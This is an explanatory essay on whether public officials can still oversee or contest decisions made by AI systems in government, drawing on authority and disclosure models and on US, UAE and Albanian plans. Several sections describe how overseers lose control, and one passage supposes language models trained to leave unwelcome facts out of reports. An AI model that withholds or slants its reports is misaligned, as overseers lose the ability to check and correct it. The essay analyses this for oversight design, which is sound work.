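# Can officials still oversee or contest the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy?

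## What it means for an official to oversee or contest a computer's output

Public agencies use computer systems to calculate benefits, choose tax returns to audit, score the risk that a child will come to harm and, more recently, draft letters and summarise case files. In most of these uses, an official, meaning a human employee of a public body, still answers for the decision. Front-line officials handle individual cases, while senior officials answer for a whole agency or policy. A system's output is whatever it gives an official, such as a decision, score, recommendation, summary or report.

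An official has formal authority when the law gives them the right to decide, and real authority when they effectively control what the agency decides. Real authority depends on who has the information. An official can therefore keep all of their formal authority while losing most of their real authority, and the question is how often that happens when a computer produces the decision or the facts behind it.

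What it means to oversee or contest a computer's output may depend on the kind of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five kinds. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn readable rules from data, while black-box systems learn rules that nobody can read directly. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, handle many tasks, and agentic systems carry out chains of actions by themselves. Researchers often blur these kinds. In a sample of highly cited papers on digital government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% opened with the dangers of one kind of system and then studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. The same mistakes are a risk when assessing oversight, because many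 documented cases concern hand-coded rules and many current plans concern agents.

### One claim, from form to appeal

Rystrøm and colleagues use the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. In an invented case, a hand-coded system enforces this rule, and a woman applies for the benefit after eight months of maternity leave.

She or a clerk enters her dates, and the file records her parental leave as unemployment. A person could first step in here, because a clerk who asks one question can correct the entry before the program runs. The program compares eight with six and returns a refusal. Nobody can intervene at that moment, but a policy officer could have prevented the refusal a year earlier by exempting parental leave when the agency wrote the rule.

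The refusal now appears on a front-line official's screen. She can open the file, telephone the claimant or ask for proof of the leave. If she disagrees, she can override the refusal, which means replacing the system's output in this case with her own decision. Somebody could also stop the decision letter before it goes out. The letter's wording matters because the claimant can't tell from "conditions not met" alone that her maternity leave caused the refusal.

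Contesting an output, as a claimant might on appeal, means challenging it through a process that can change it. If the reviewing officer only reruns the program on the same dates, the result will be the same refusal, and the claimant has not contested it. Officials can also contest outputs by reporting the faulty rule to whoever maintains it. This does more than an override, which corrects one claimant's case but leaves the rule in place, so the next woman who returns from leave will also be refused.

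To oversee the system covers all of this: watching its outputs, noticing when they are wrong and being able to correct or stop them.

### Four ways to place the official

Agencies give the official one of four roles, and the quickest way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if she does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the official does | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | Makes the decision, with the output as one input | There is no decision |
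| The official approves | Signs off, changes or rejects a ready-made decision | The decision waits |
| The official monitors | Watches, and can stop or reverse a decision | The decision takes effect |
| No official acts | Nothing in the single case | The decision takes effect, and only a complaint or appeal can reach it |

Strictly, having a human in the loop means that a person must act before an output takes effect, so only the top two rows qualify. People also use the phrase more loosely. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, a news report on the US federal government, applies it to a staff member who controls whether an AI tool "starts or stops an action", which includes the third row. Engineers call the third row "human on the loop", meaning that a person could intervene but need not.

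Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems. It comes from robotics, where signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back. A benefit decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means being informed, without being expected to act, so an agency can use the phrase for an official who merely receives copies. Wilson and colleagues ask whether a system acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction, and whether the human forms a view before or after seeing the machine's. These are good questions to ask about any system, though Wilson and colleagues argue from language and history and do not measure any agency's practice.

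The distinctions between the rows also blur in practice. An official with a long queue and a button marked "approve" may come to treat the decision as already made. One reason is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Oversight also depends on the form of the output. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. The official can compare a score with the file, but if a summary has replaced the file, she cannot see what the summary leaves out.

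### What control consists of

To control an output, an official must notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, have the power to change it, and be free to use that power. Any one of these can fail on its own. In the maternity case, the screen may show "unemployed: 8 months" and give the official no reason to suspect an error. She may notice the leave but wrongly believe that it counts as unemployment. She may judge correctly but find that the software has no field for a different answer. Or the field may exist, but each time she uses it she has to write a justification and have an awkward talk about targets.

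Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues turned similar ideas into a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Oversight features widely in official policy (a survey by Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, covered 41 policy documents), but few had spelled out when it works. Sterz and colleagues, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, reason that if oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, an overseer is effective when she can reduce it, which requires four conditions.

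Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or her workplace ignores her input by default; Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real option. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would do. The overseer can be ignorant of a good deal and still know enough. Self-control is the ability to choose any course open to her and follow through with it, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else the decision affects.

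The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so they conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a legal test. Even as a moral test, it is uncomfortable for agencies, because it implies that an official who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent a bad outcome cannot be blamed for it, whatever her job title.

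*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, offers a little experimental support for the link. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the drone's crash. These are reports of how overseers felt, and they may not carry over to officials, because a wrong refusal is far less visible than a drone crash.

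The definition rests on argument, and Sterz and colleagues keep it deliberately vague. What counts as "sufficient" knowledge or "fitting" intentions varies with the setting, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. They also set no separate condition for pressure from an employer. Instead, they cover it in a list of factors that help or hinder the overseer, including time pressure, conflicting roles and the duty to file a report after each override. The scheme is therefore better for finding what is missing from an official's position than for certifying that nothing is missing.

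#### The front-line official

The benefits official seems to meet the four conditions unevenly. She has good access to the claimant, whom she can telephone, but poor access to the system, whose rules and data sources she may never have seen. If she sees the refusal before she reads the file, it can steer her attention towards facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues mention letting officials reach their own view first as a remedy. Her causal power depends on the software and on what happens to its output afterwards. Staff using Australia's aged care assessment tool, for instance, could not change the result.

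The official may have conflicting intentions, because she is supposed to catch the system's mistakes and also clear her queue, and every mistake she catches slows the queue. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and check the tool for unfairness. This is partly a matter of job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) maps the four conditions onto features of a decent job, such as autonomy, a stimulating task and the sense that one's contribution counts, but acknowledges that design may not stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

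#### The head of the agency

The head of the same agency has the opposite problem. On paper she has enormous causal power, since she can suspend the system, order a new rule or end the supplier's contract. But she lacks epistemic access, mostly because there are too many cases to read. The US agency that regulates trucking firms handles about 500,000 inspections a year, according to FedScoop, or roughly 2,000 every working day. Nobody running such an agency reads individual cases. She reads counts, averages and written summaries, which are either outputs themselves or based on outputs. Her monthly figures record the claim of the woman back from maternity leave only as one more closed on time.

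An official may go years without seeing a single case, and the errors that would alarm her look like ordinary work. She is also exposed to withholding, where the system or the people who run it have information she needs but, for whatever reason, it does not reach her. A supplier may conceal a fault, a dashboard may have no column for it, or a language model may leave it out of a summary.

To check a system's output, an official needs an independent channel, a source of information about cases or outcomes that does not pass through that system. This could be complaints that go straight to her office, or a team that phones a random sample of refused claimants. Her staff could also plant seeded cases, test cases with a known right answer mixed in with the real ones, and see whether anybody catches the wrong results. Assurance is evidence, gathered by someone other than the operator, that a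 system does what law and policy require.

Some writers would direct her attention to the system's design instead. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the real judgements are now made there, when designers choose what a system should optimise, which data it uses and how much fairness to trade for efficiency. Officials who approve the outputs then deal with the effects of these choices and never see the causes. This is clearly right in the maternity case, where the fault lay in the rule. It is also somewhat encouraging for senior officials, who have more say over a system's purpose than over any one of its outputs. But Santoro's example is an imaginary city, and a sound rule can still produce a wrong decision from bad data, such as a clerk's wrong entry. An agency head who approved every objective in advance would still need some way to learn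 what the system decided.

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", the World Co-ordinator suspects the Machines that run the global economy, but no human can follow their calculations well enough to check them. He questions his regional deputies and a robot psychologist. The psychologist offers a theory of what the Machines are doing, but he has no way to test it.

### How far governments have gone

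Some officials already describe the human check as a limit they cannot accept. In May 2026 Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, told a conference that for "transformative" uses he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop". Otherwise, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor". The department's plan was more modest. According to FedScoop, AI agents would request documents from trucking firms and take over other low-risk tasks, so that the regulator could reach fraudulent carriers that now escape inspection. Saini also said that the government has to be able to explain its decisions, and that agencies could offload the "benign" ones. The department was still only considering these changes.

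Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contractors to do it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would let agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, a strong risk framework and continuous monitoring of the networks. Those conditions limit the damage an agent can do, but they do much less to show whether its decisions are right. Rojas also wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", which leaves the official with the system's own account of what it did.

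Others disagree. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of humans in the loop at the same event as Rojas. At the earlier conference, Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said that her side of the department would "never take the human being out of the equation", and Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said "We are never going to replace humans". None of these conference remarks is binding. They are also less opposed to Saini's view than they sound, since an agency can move every employee from approving decisions to monitoring them and still claim that it has replaced no one. A FedScoop commentary on federal policy, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, emphasises whether the reviewer has the information, time and backing to challenge the system, and whether someone has the power to suspend it.

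The United Arab Emirates has announced the largest plan. On 23 April 2026 its cabinet said that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, in phases that depend on performance reviews, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI models could now run "an independent series of actions without human intervention", as quoted in Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*. By August the slogan at a workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The two statements seem to fit different rows of the table, and neither specifies which row will apply to a given service.

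On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, and two days later the government named its first 17 technology partners. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the targets: train 80,000 federal employees, cut operation times by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and keep at least 90% of the systems on secure government infrastructure. None of these targets measures how often an official checks or reverses an output.

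Much less is in use. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* reports that the government rolled out some early agents for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. Mira, a concierge assistant for citizens, is due only in March 2027. The headline target also depends on which services are counted. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the firm Reem Finance, thought 50% was achievable if "AI-assisted" services count, but he saw trust and accountability still holding back autonomous decisions in complex areas.

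Albania's case has drawn more attention and involves less automation. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as "minister" for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* recounts that Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. The assistant is still the part in daily use, with about 20,000 interactions a day according to government figures in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that Diella's role in awarding contracts was still unclear, that the project was "still in development" and that no named person answered for it. By then investigators were looking into the agency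 that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. A senior official who depends on such a system needs to check the people who run it as well as its output.

The dates for AI in procurement keep changing. In March 2026 Rama wanted the reform complete by 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised a start "within autumn" in the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), but the government's news agency, MIA, gave autumn of the following year in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama then announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) dates that announcement to 17 November. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, work was only beginning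 on the new procurement system, whose AI would analyse risk and prepare documents.

In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also promised that the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page. They could then check the award without relying on the system, if the pages include the original bids and the reasons for the award, not only the system's output. He did not say who could change the award if a bidder found a mistake.

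## What theory predicts when officials depend on a system for their information

### The political master as an amateur

Depending on staff for information was a problem for rulers long before computers. In *Bureaucracy*, an essay published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political "master" facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. He applied this to kings, elected presidents, parliaments and voters, who all had the right to give orders but knew far less than the people who carried them out. He was writing about human officials, who he thought widened the gap on purpose by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret far beyond what diplomacy or defence required.

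Weber thought that an absolute monarch, despite his apparent power, was in one sense the weakest master of a bureaucracy, because he depended on it alone for his information. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his administration ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king could often achieve more, since public criticism helped him to control the experts. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to report provincial events directly to the Shah, over the heads of the local authorities, and anyone could complain to him by wire. At least on paper, this gave the Shah an independent source of information.

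Rulers also set experts against one another. They presided over councils where other members voted on each specialist's paper, to get a full picture without handing over the decision. According to Weber, these councils disappeared once rulers cared more about unified administration than about thorough preparation. An agency that automates mainly to cut processing times makes a similar choice.

Weber supports these claims with historical examples but no measurements, and he thought nobody could settle in advance whether a bureaucracy's power grows as it spreads. An official therefore cannot use his account to estimate how often the expert, or the system, decides for her.

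### Signing without deciding

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's observation into a mathematical model of companies and governments with people at every level. A superior and a subordinate each investigate several options, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the superior learns everything, she picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she would probably do worse by picking blindly. He then has real authority, although she could legally overrule him. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

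The superior could be a front-line official and the subordinate a computer system. If the official informs herself on 10% of 1,000 files, she decides 100 on her own knowledge. If the system has the relevant information on 99% of files, it has an informed answer for 891 of the other 900, and she approves all 891. The system therefore settles about 89% of cases, although she signs every one.

She isn't being lazy. Let *h* be the share of files on which she informs herself, *m* the share on which the system is informed, and *a* the value to her of the system's choice, where 1 is the value of the best possible decision. Before counting the cost of her time, an average file is worth

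*h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *a*

If the system's choices are worth 95% of the best ones, this comes to about 0.95. If she refused to sign anything she had not studied, it would be 0.10. Even if the system's choices were worth only half as much as the best ones, signing everything would give her about 0.55. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives an example of such deference by a judge. During the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical air pollution dispute, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

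The calculation relies on assumptions that suit a company choosing projects better than an agency handling claims. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who knows nothing will admit it. But a hand-coded benefits program returns an answer for every file, including the nine here where nobody knows the right one, so its real share of the decisions is 90%. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite option always does the superior some good. But wrongly refusing a benefit does harm, and if such harm is common or serious enough, an official should not sign decisions she has not checked.

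A footnote in their article covers a case closer to this one, in which one of the options would do harm and the subordinate can prove which. The superior still doesn't know which option is best, but she can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows her it is not the harmful one. In the maternity case from the previous section, the official could decline to sign any rejection until the file showed why the claimant had been out of work. She could do this without understanding the program, as long as she knew which mistake to guard against.

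The model also predicts how much effort she will put into checking files herself. The benefit of informing herself on one more file is 1 − *m* × *a*, because she would get *m* × *a* from the system anyway. If the system is informed on half the files and makes choices worth 95% of the best, this benefit is 0.525. If it is informed on 99% of them, the benefit is 0.06. Her incentive to read the files therefore falls by almost nine-tenths, even if she has no automation bias and judges the system accurately.

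A larger caseload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who divides her attention among many subordinates, each of whom makes further attention more burdensome. If that burden rises with the square of her attention, doubling an official's caseload halves the share of files she can inform herself about. When a decision will soon lose its value, a superior makes only a cursory check, or signs without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough.

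Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation always overloads its managers somewhat. A subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for information, and an overloaded boss can't overrule him often. This is a good argument for leaving human staff some freedom, but it gives an agency no reason to overload the officials who check software, because a program collects the same data whether or not anyone overrules it.

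An agency's weakest point is the value of *a*. Signing makes sense only if the system's choices are good, and the official can learn whether they are only from files she has studied herself or from some other independent channel. So she also uses the 100 files she studies to judge whether to trust the system with the other 900. If she stops reading them, her trust rests on old evidence. If she reads only the files the system flags, she learns nothing about the rest.

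For the same reason, a count of overrides is hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as one way to measure real authority, corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled. But an official who overrides 1% of outputs may be working with an excellent system, or she may know too little to disagree with a bad one.

### When a better tool leaves the official knowing less

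So far the system's quality has been fixed, but an agency can also choose how good a system to buy and who makes the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), study this choice with a related model. In it, the AI's choices fit the organisation's goals better than the employee's do, but the organisation may need the employee to put effort into learning which choice is right. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey teaches, compared the danger that employees stop making this effort to people falling asleep at the wheel.

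Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an official working alone gets 80% of cases right. The agency then buys a tool that settles some cases correctly and passes her the rest. Her effort now matters only in the cases she receives, so she puts less of it into learning the rules and the local facts. Say her success rate falls in proportion to the share of cases she receives, which is what Aghion and Tirole's equations imply if the burden of effort rises with the square of effort. If the tool settles half the cases, she gets 40% of the other half right. Together they get 50% + 20% = 70% of all cases right, fewer than she did alone. The tool has to settle 75% of cases for the pair to get back to 80%. If it settles 90%, her decline hardly matters, and together they reach about 91%.

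So a mediocre tool can do more damage than a very good one if the official's effort responds strongly enough to the tool. An official who takes pride in her work might keep her success rate at 80% whatever the tool does, and then every improvement in the tool would help. The example also assumes that the tool flags the cases it can't settle. A tool that answers every case gives her much less indication of where to look.

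Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that wants its employee to keep making an effort is more likely to give the employee the final decision, spend less on making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased. The algebra from the previous model helps to explain all three. If the tool makes the final decision, the official's learning is useful only in the cases the tool leaves open, a share of 1 − *m*. If she makes the final decision, her learning is also useful when the tool's answer differs from what she would choose, so the benefit is 1 − *m* × *a*. If the tool is informed on 90% of cases and its answers are worth half as much to her as her own choice, giving her the final decision raises the benefit from 0.10 to 0.55. Lowering the tool's reliability reduces *m*, and bias reduces *a*, so both give her more reason to find out for herself.

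A public agency would have trouble acting on the last two findings, because it would be using a worse tool to decide claims just to keep its staff alert, and claimants would suffer from any errors the staff missed. Seeded cases might keep staff alert with less harm, because missing one doesn't hurt a real person.

Giving the official the final word is more acceptable, and many agencies say they already do. But in these models the final word motivates her only if she gains something from a right decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate earns a fixed wage and works for other benefits, such as interesting tasks or a better career, which fairly describes many civil servants. If the agency rewards only speed, having the final word gives the official no added reason to learn.

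### What silence gives away

A senior official who suspects that her reports leave something out has to judge from the reports themselves, including what is missing from them.

Aghion and Tirole give a superior some reason for suspicion. They ask when a subordinate would pass on information that makes it easier for her to check his work. Sharing it hurts him in one way, because a better-informed superior overrules him more often. He gains overall only if the value to him of her preferred choice, as a fraction of the value of his own, is higher than the probability that he is informed. If he is informed 99% of the time, her choice must be worth more than 99% as much to him as his own. A subordinate who knows nearly everything therefore has little reason to share such information unless the two of them want almost the same things.

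Suppose a contractor runs an agency's fraud-scoring system. The system's performance each month can be anywhere from 0 (disastrous) to 100 (excellent), with every value equally likely. The contractor wants the head of the agency to think well of the system. It can show her that month's test result or keep quiet, but it can't forge the result, because she can have it checked.

If the official knows that the contractor has the result, the contractor can't hide a bad one by keeping quiet. If the contractor reveals only results above 80, the official will take silence to mean a result between 0 and 80, or 40 on average, so a contractor with a 60 does better by revealing it. But if it reveals everything above 40, silence implies 20 on average, and a contractor with a 30 will want to reveal it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the contractor reveals everything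 and silence can only mean the worst possible result.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them or be vague about them, but he cannot misreport them. Milgrom shows that if communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year. By the same logic, a senior official who reads that a system's accuracy is "above 70%" should assume it is 70%.

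If this held widely, senior officials could oversee an expert system without any expertise by assuming the worst whenever a report has a gap. But the argument fails fairly easily. If disclosure costs the contractor the equivalent of 10 points, say because an outside laboratory has to certify each result, it will hide everything below 20. Showing a result of 20 earns it 20 − 10 = 10, which is also what she will assume if it stays silent.

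#### When the contractor may not know

The argument fails in a more troubling way when she can't tell whether the contractor has a result at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, some managers don't have the information and can't prove that they don't, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, gives the condition that determines how much such a manager will hide.

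For the fraud-scoring contractor, let *p* be the chance that it knows the month's result, and let *t* be the cut-off below which it stays silent. The head of the agency can hear nothing for either of two reasons:

- The contractor does not know the result. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the result is 50 on average.
- The contractor knows the result and it is below *t*. This has probability *p* × *t*/100, and the result is *t*/2 on average.

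Her best estimate after a silence is the average of 50 and *t*/2, weighted by these probabilities:

[(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

At the cut-off, the contractor gains nothing either way. If it shows the result, she believes *t*, and if it stays silent, she believes the estimate above, so the two must be equal. Setting the estimate equal to *t* and multiplying out gives

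*pt*² + 200(1 − *p*)*t* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0

The positive solution is simple if *r* stands for the square root of 1 − *p*:

*t* = 100*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

At *p* = 0.5, *r* is 0.707 and *t* is 41.4. At *p* = 0.9, *r* is 0.316 and *t* is 24.0. Substituting *t* into the two probabilities shows that the contractor is silent in a share *r* of months and is hiding something in a share 1 − *r* of those silent months.

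| Chance that the contractor knows | What it hides | Months without a report | Silences that hide a known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Results below 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Results below 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Results below 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Results below 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

As the contractor becomes better informed, it hides a narrower range of results and each silence looks more suspicious. But the share of months in which it hides a result rises before it falls, from 21% at *p* = 0.5 to 25% at *p* = 0.75, then down to 22% at *p* = 0.9 and 9% at *p* = 0.99. Better monitoring of the system's performance may therefore do little to make the contractor more candid with the head of the agency until the contractor almost always knows the results.

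Her estimates are right on average because she allows for withholding, but they are still wrong in individual cases. At *p* = 0.5 she puts every silent month at 41.4. The results that the contractor hides average 20.7, so she overrates those months by about 20 points on average. When the contractor doesn't know the result, the average is 50, so she underrates those months by nearly 9 points on average, even though the contractor hid nothing.

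The outcome is much worse if she takes silence at face value and assumes 50, because the contractor then hides everything below 50. At *p* = 0.5 the true average in silent months is about 42, so her estimate is 8 points too high. At *p* = 0.9 the average is about 30, so her estimate is 20 points too high. Her error is therefore larger when the contractor is better informed, which is also when she is most likely to regard its silence as reliable.

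The calculation suggests that the agency should ask whether the contractor knows the result before asking what it is. If the agency has a log of every test the contractor ran, kept by someone other than the contractor, the contractor cannot claim ignorance about those tests, and Milgrom's reasoning applies again. The log only has to show that the results exist and doesn't need to include them.

Real senders are often more forthcoming than the model predicts. Smith points out that company managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often they do. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but managers may also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. Contractors and civil servants may have similar reasons to disclose. The percentages in the table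 follow from the assumptions and do not measure how much real contractors withhold.

### Statements that the official cannot check

All of this assumed that the contractor couldn't lie. If nobody can check the result, a contractor that wants the agency head's estimate to be as high as possible will report 100 every month. She learns nothing from this and should keep her estimate at 50. Her scepticism no longer pushes the contractor to reveal its result, because a contractor with a terrible result can make the same claim as one with an excellent result.

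Unverifiable statements can still be useful if the two sides want similar things. Aghion and Tirole call such information "soft" and treat it as only a suggestion about what to choose, though the superior may still do well to follow it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much detail such statements can convey. Suppose the contractor would like her estimate to be exactly 10 points too high. In their model, it can credibly tell her only whether the result is above or below 30. She would not believe anything more precise, because the contractor would have a reason to overstate the result.

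So it matters a great deal whether an official can check what a system gives her. If a language model's summary cites a page of the case file for each statement, she can verify any statement by opening the file, though she can't tell from the citations what the summary omits. A fraud score of 73 usually comes with no source she can check. Whoever supplies the score can offer reassurance about how it works, but if she can't test that reassurance, it counts as soft information under the theory.

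### Software that has no aims

It may seem wrong to apply models of self-interested senders to a hand-coded benefits program or a formula that scores tax returns. Neither has interests of its own, whereas contractors want their contracts renewed and unit heads want good reviews.

Part of this reasoning still applies when nobody withholds facts on purpose, because what an official should conclude from a missing fact depends on which kinds of fact tend to go missing. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a reporting system loses 60% of those below 50 and 20% of those above because of how its forms are designed. The missing results then average 37.5, so when a report is missing she should lower her estimate from 50 to that figure, just as she would with a mildly dishonest contractor. If the system loses good and bad results equally often, she learns nothing from a gap and should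 stay at 50.

Bad news may go missing more often than other news, because designers make fields for the situations they foresee, and a program is more likely to go wrong in situations they didn't. In the maternity case, the lack of a field for parental leave both caused the wrong refusal and kept it out of the monthly figures. This tendency is plausible, but it would have to be tested for each system.

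The pressure to disclose disappears when the sender is software without aims. Milgrom's salesman reveals his data because he knows the buyer will assume the worst if he doesn't. Benefits software doesn't react to suspicion, so the gaps in its reports will remain even if the head of the agency assumes the worst about each one. Dye's cut-off doesn't apply either, because it depends on a sender who considers what she will believe. With such software, she can't use assumptions about motives to work out how much is missing, so she has to measure it, for example by tracing a sample of real cases through to the report.

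The people around the software do have motives, and unintended gaps in its records can make it harder to detect when they withhold information deliberately. Smith notes that Dye's result also holds if some senders do not care what the reader thinks. A sender with something to hide can then stay silent and pass for one of them. Similarly, a contractor whose system often fails to record things can withhold a record and plausibly say that the system never made it.

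Language models and the agents built on them fall somewhere between these cases. Developers train many of them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer reassuring reports, this training could make the models less likely to report unwelcome facts. Their reports would then resemble those of a sender who wants a high estimate, whether or not the models have aims of their own. Whether current models omit facts in this way is an empirical question.

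The model of formal and real authority carries over to software more easily. The calculation that the system settles 89% of cases depends only on who is informed and how often. The system's choices can fit the official's goals by design as well as through shared interests. Only the model's results about a subordinate's effort and willingness to communicate assume that the subordinate has something to gain.

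### What dependence does over the years

These models describe a single decision, made once or repeatedly, with an official whose ability to learn stays the same. Over many years, relying on a system may also change who is available to check it.

The legal philosopher John Danaher gave an early version of this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He built on an argument against rule by the wise, which holds that even if experts would make better decisions, they may lack the right to rule people who can't see why those decisions are better. Danaher argued that algorithms raise the same problem, because they can improve public decisions while making it harder for people to understand and take part in them. He considered both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, but doubted that either would work without giving up other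 things people value. His main concern was legitimacy, so his argument would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to work in them. When AI takes over that work, they argue, people lose this influence and some of their practical control through votes and purchases. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each replacement may look sensible by itself, and the losses may reinforce each other, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be impossible to reverse. Their argument covers whole societies, and although each step is plausible, they don't estimate how likely it is.

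If an agency's system works well, its officials may read fewer files. As they read less, they may lose the skill to judge a file without help, and the agency may see no reason to replace them when they retire. New staff would then learn the job from the system's outputs. Eventually nobody could say what the right answer would have been in a disputed case, and the records would contain only what the system was built to store. If the share of files that officials look into themselves falls from 10% to 2%, the system's share of decisions rises only from 89% to 97%, but the agency loses four-fifths of the cases it could have used to judge whether to trust the system.

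Weber thought that a bureaucracy depends on its files and, even more, on the trained habits of its officials. He argued that if revolutionaries burned the public records, the old order would keep running because people would go on following the rules they knew. An automated agency may instead have complete files and nobody in the habit of using them. Weber also warned that if a bureaucracy stops working, improvised replacements can hardly cope with the resulting chaos. An official who could suspend a failing system may hesitate for this reason.

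Caputo objects that AI could make government easier to check. He says the expertise US agencies need to solve technical problems has long made their work incomprehensible to courts, Congress and the public. The recent revision of a single air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could translate such material, identify its assumptions and let outsiders query large records easily. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superior would need less effort to inform herself, so she would do it more often.

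This objection is serious because the whole problem comes from how hard it is to become informed. It is strongest when the overseer's tool is independent of the agency's system. If both use the same model or the same incomplete database, the overseer's tool will tend to miss what the agency's system missed. Caputo also concedes that even the parts agencies could build with current technology need testing, monitoring and legal safeguards. He notes that the US government is cutting its expert staff while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which they class as high-impact. The staff being cut include people who would have to test the new tools.

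John Zerilli and colleagues raise another objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. An experienced caseworker may not be able to explain her judgement either, and the reasons she writes down may not be her real ones. This objection weakens Danaher's argument more than it weakens the argument about lost skills, because caseworkers who can't fully explain themselves can still check each other's files, while an agency without caseworkers can't do that.

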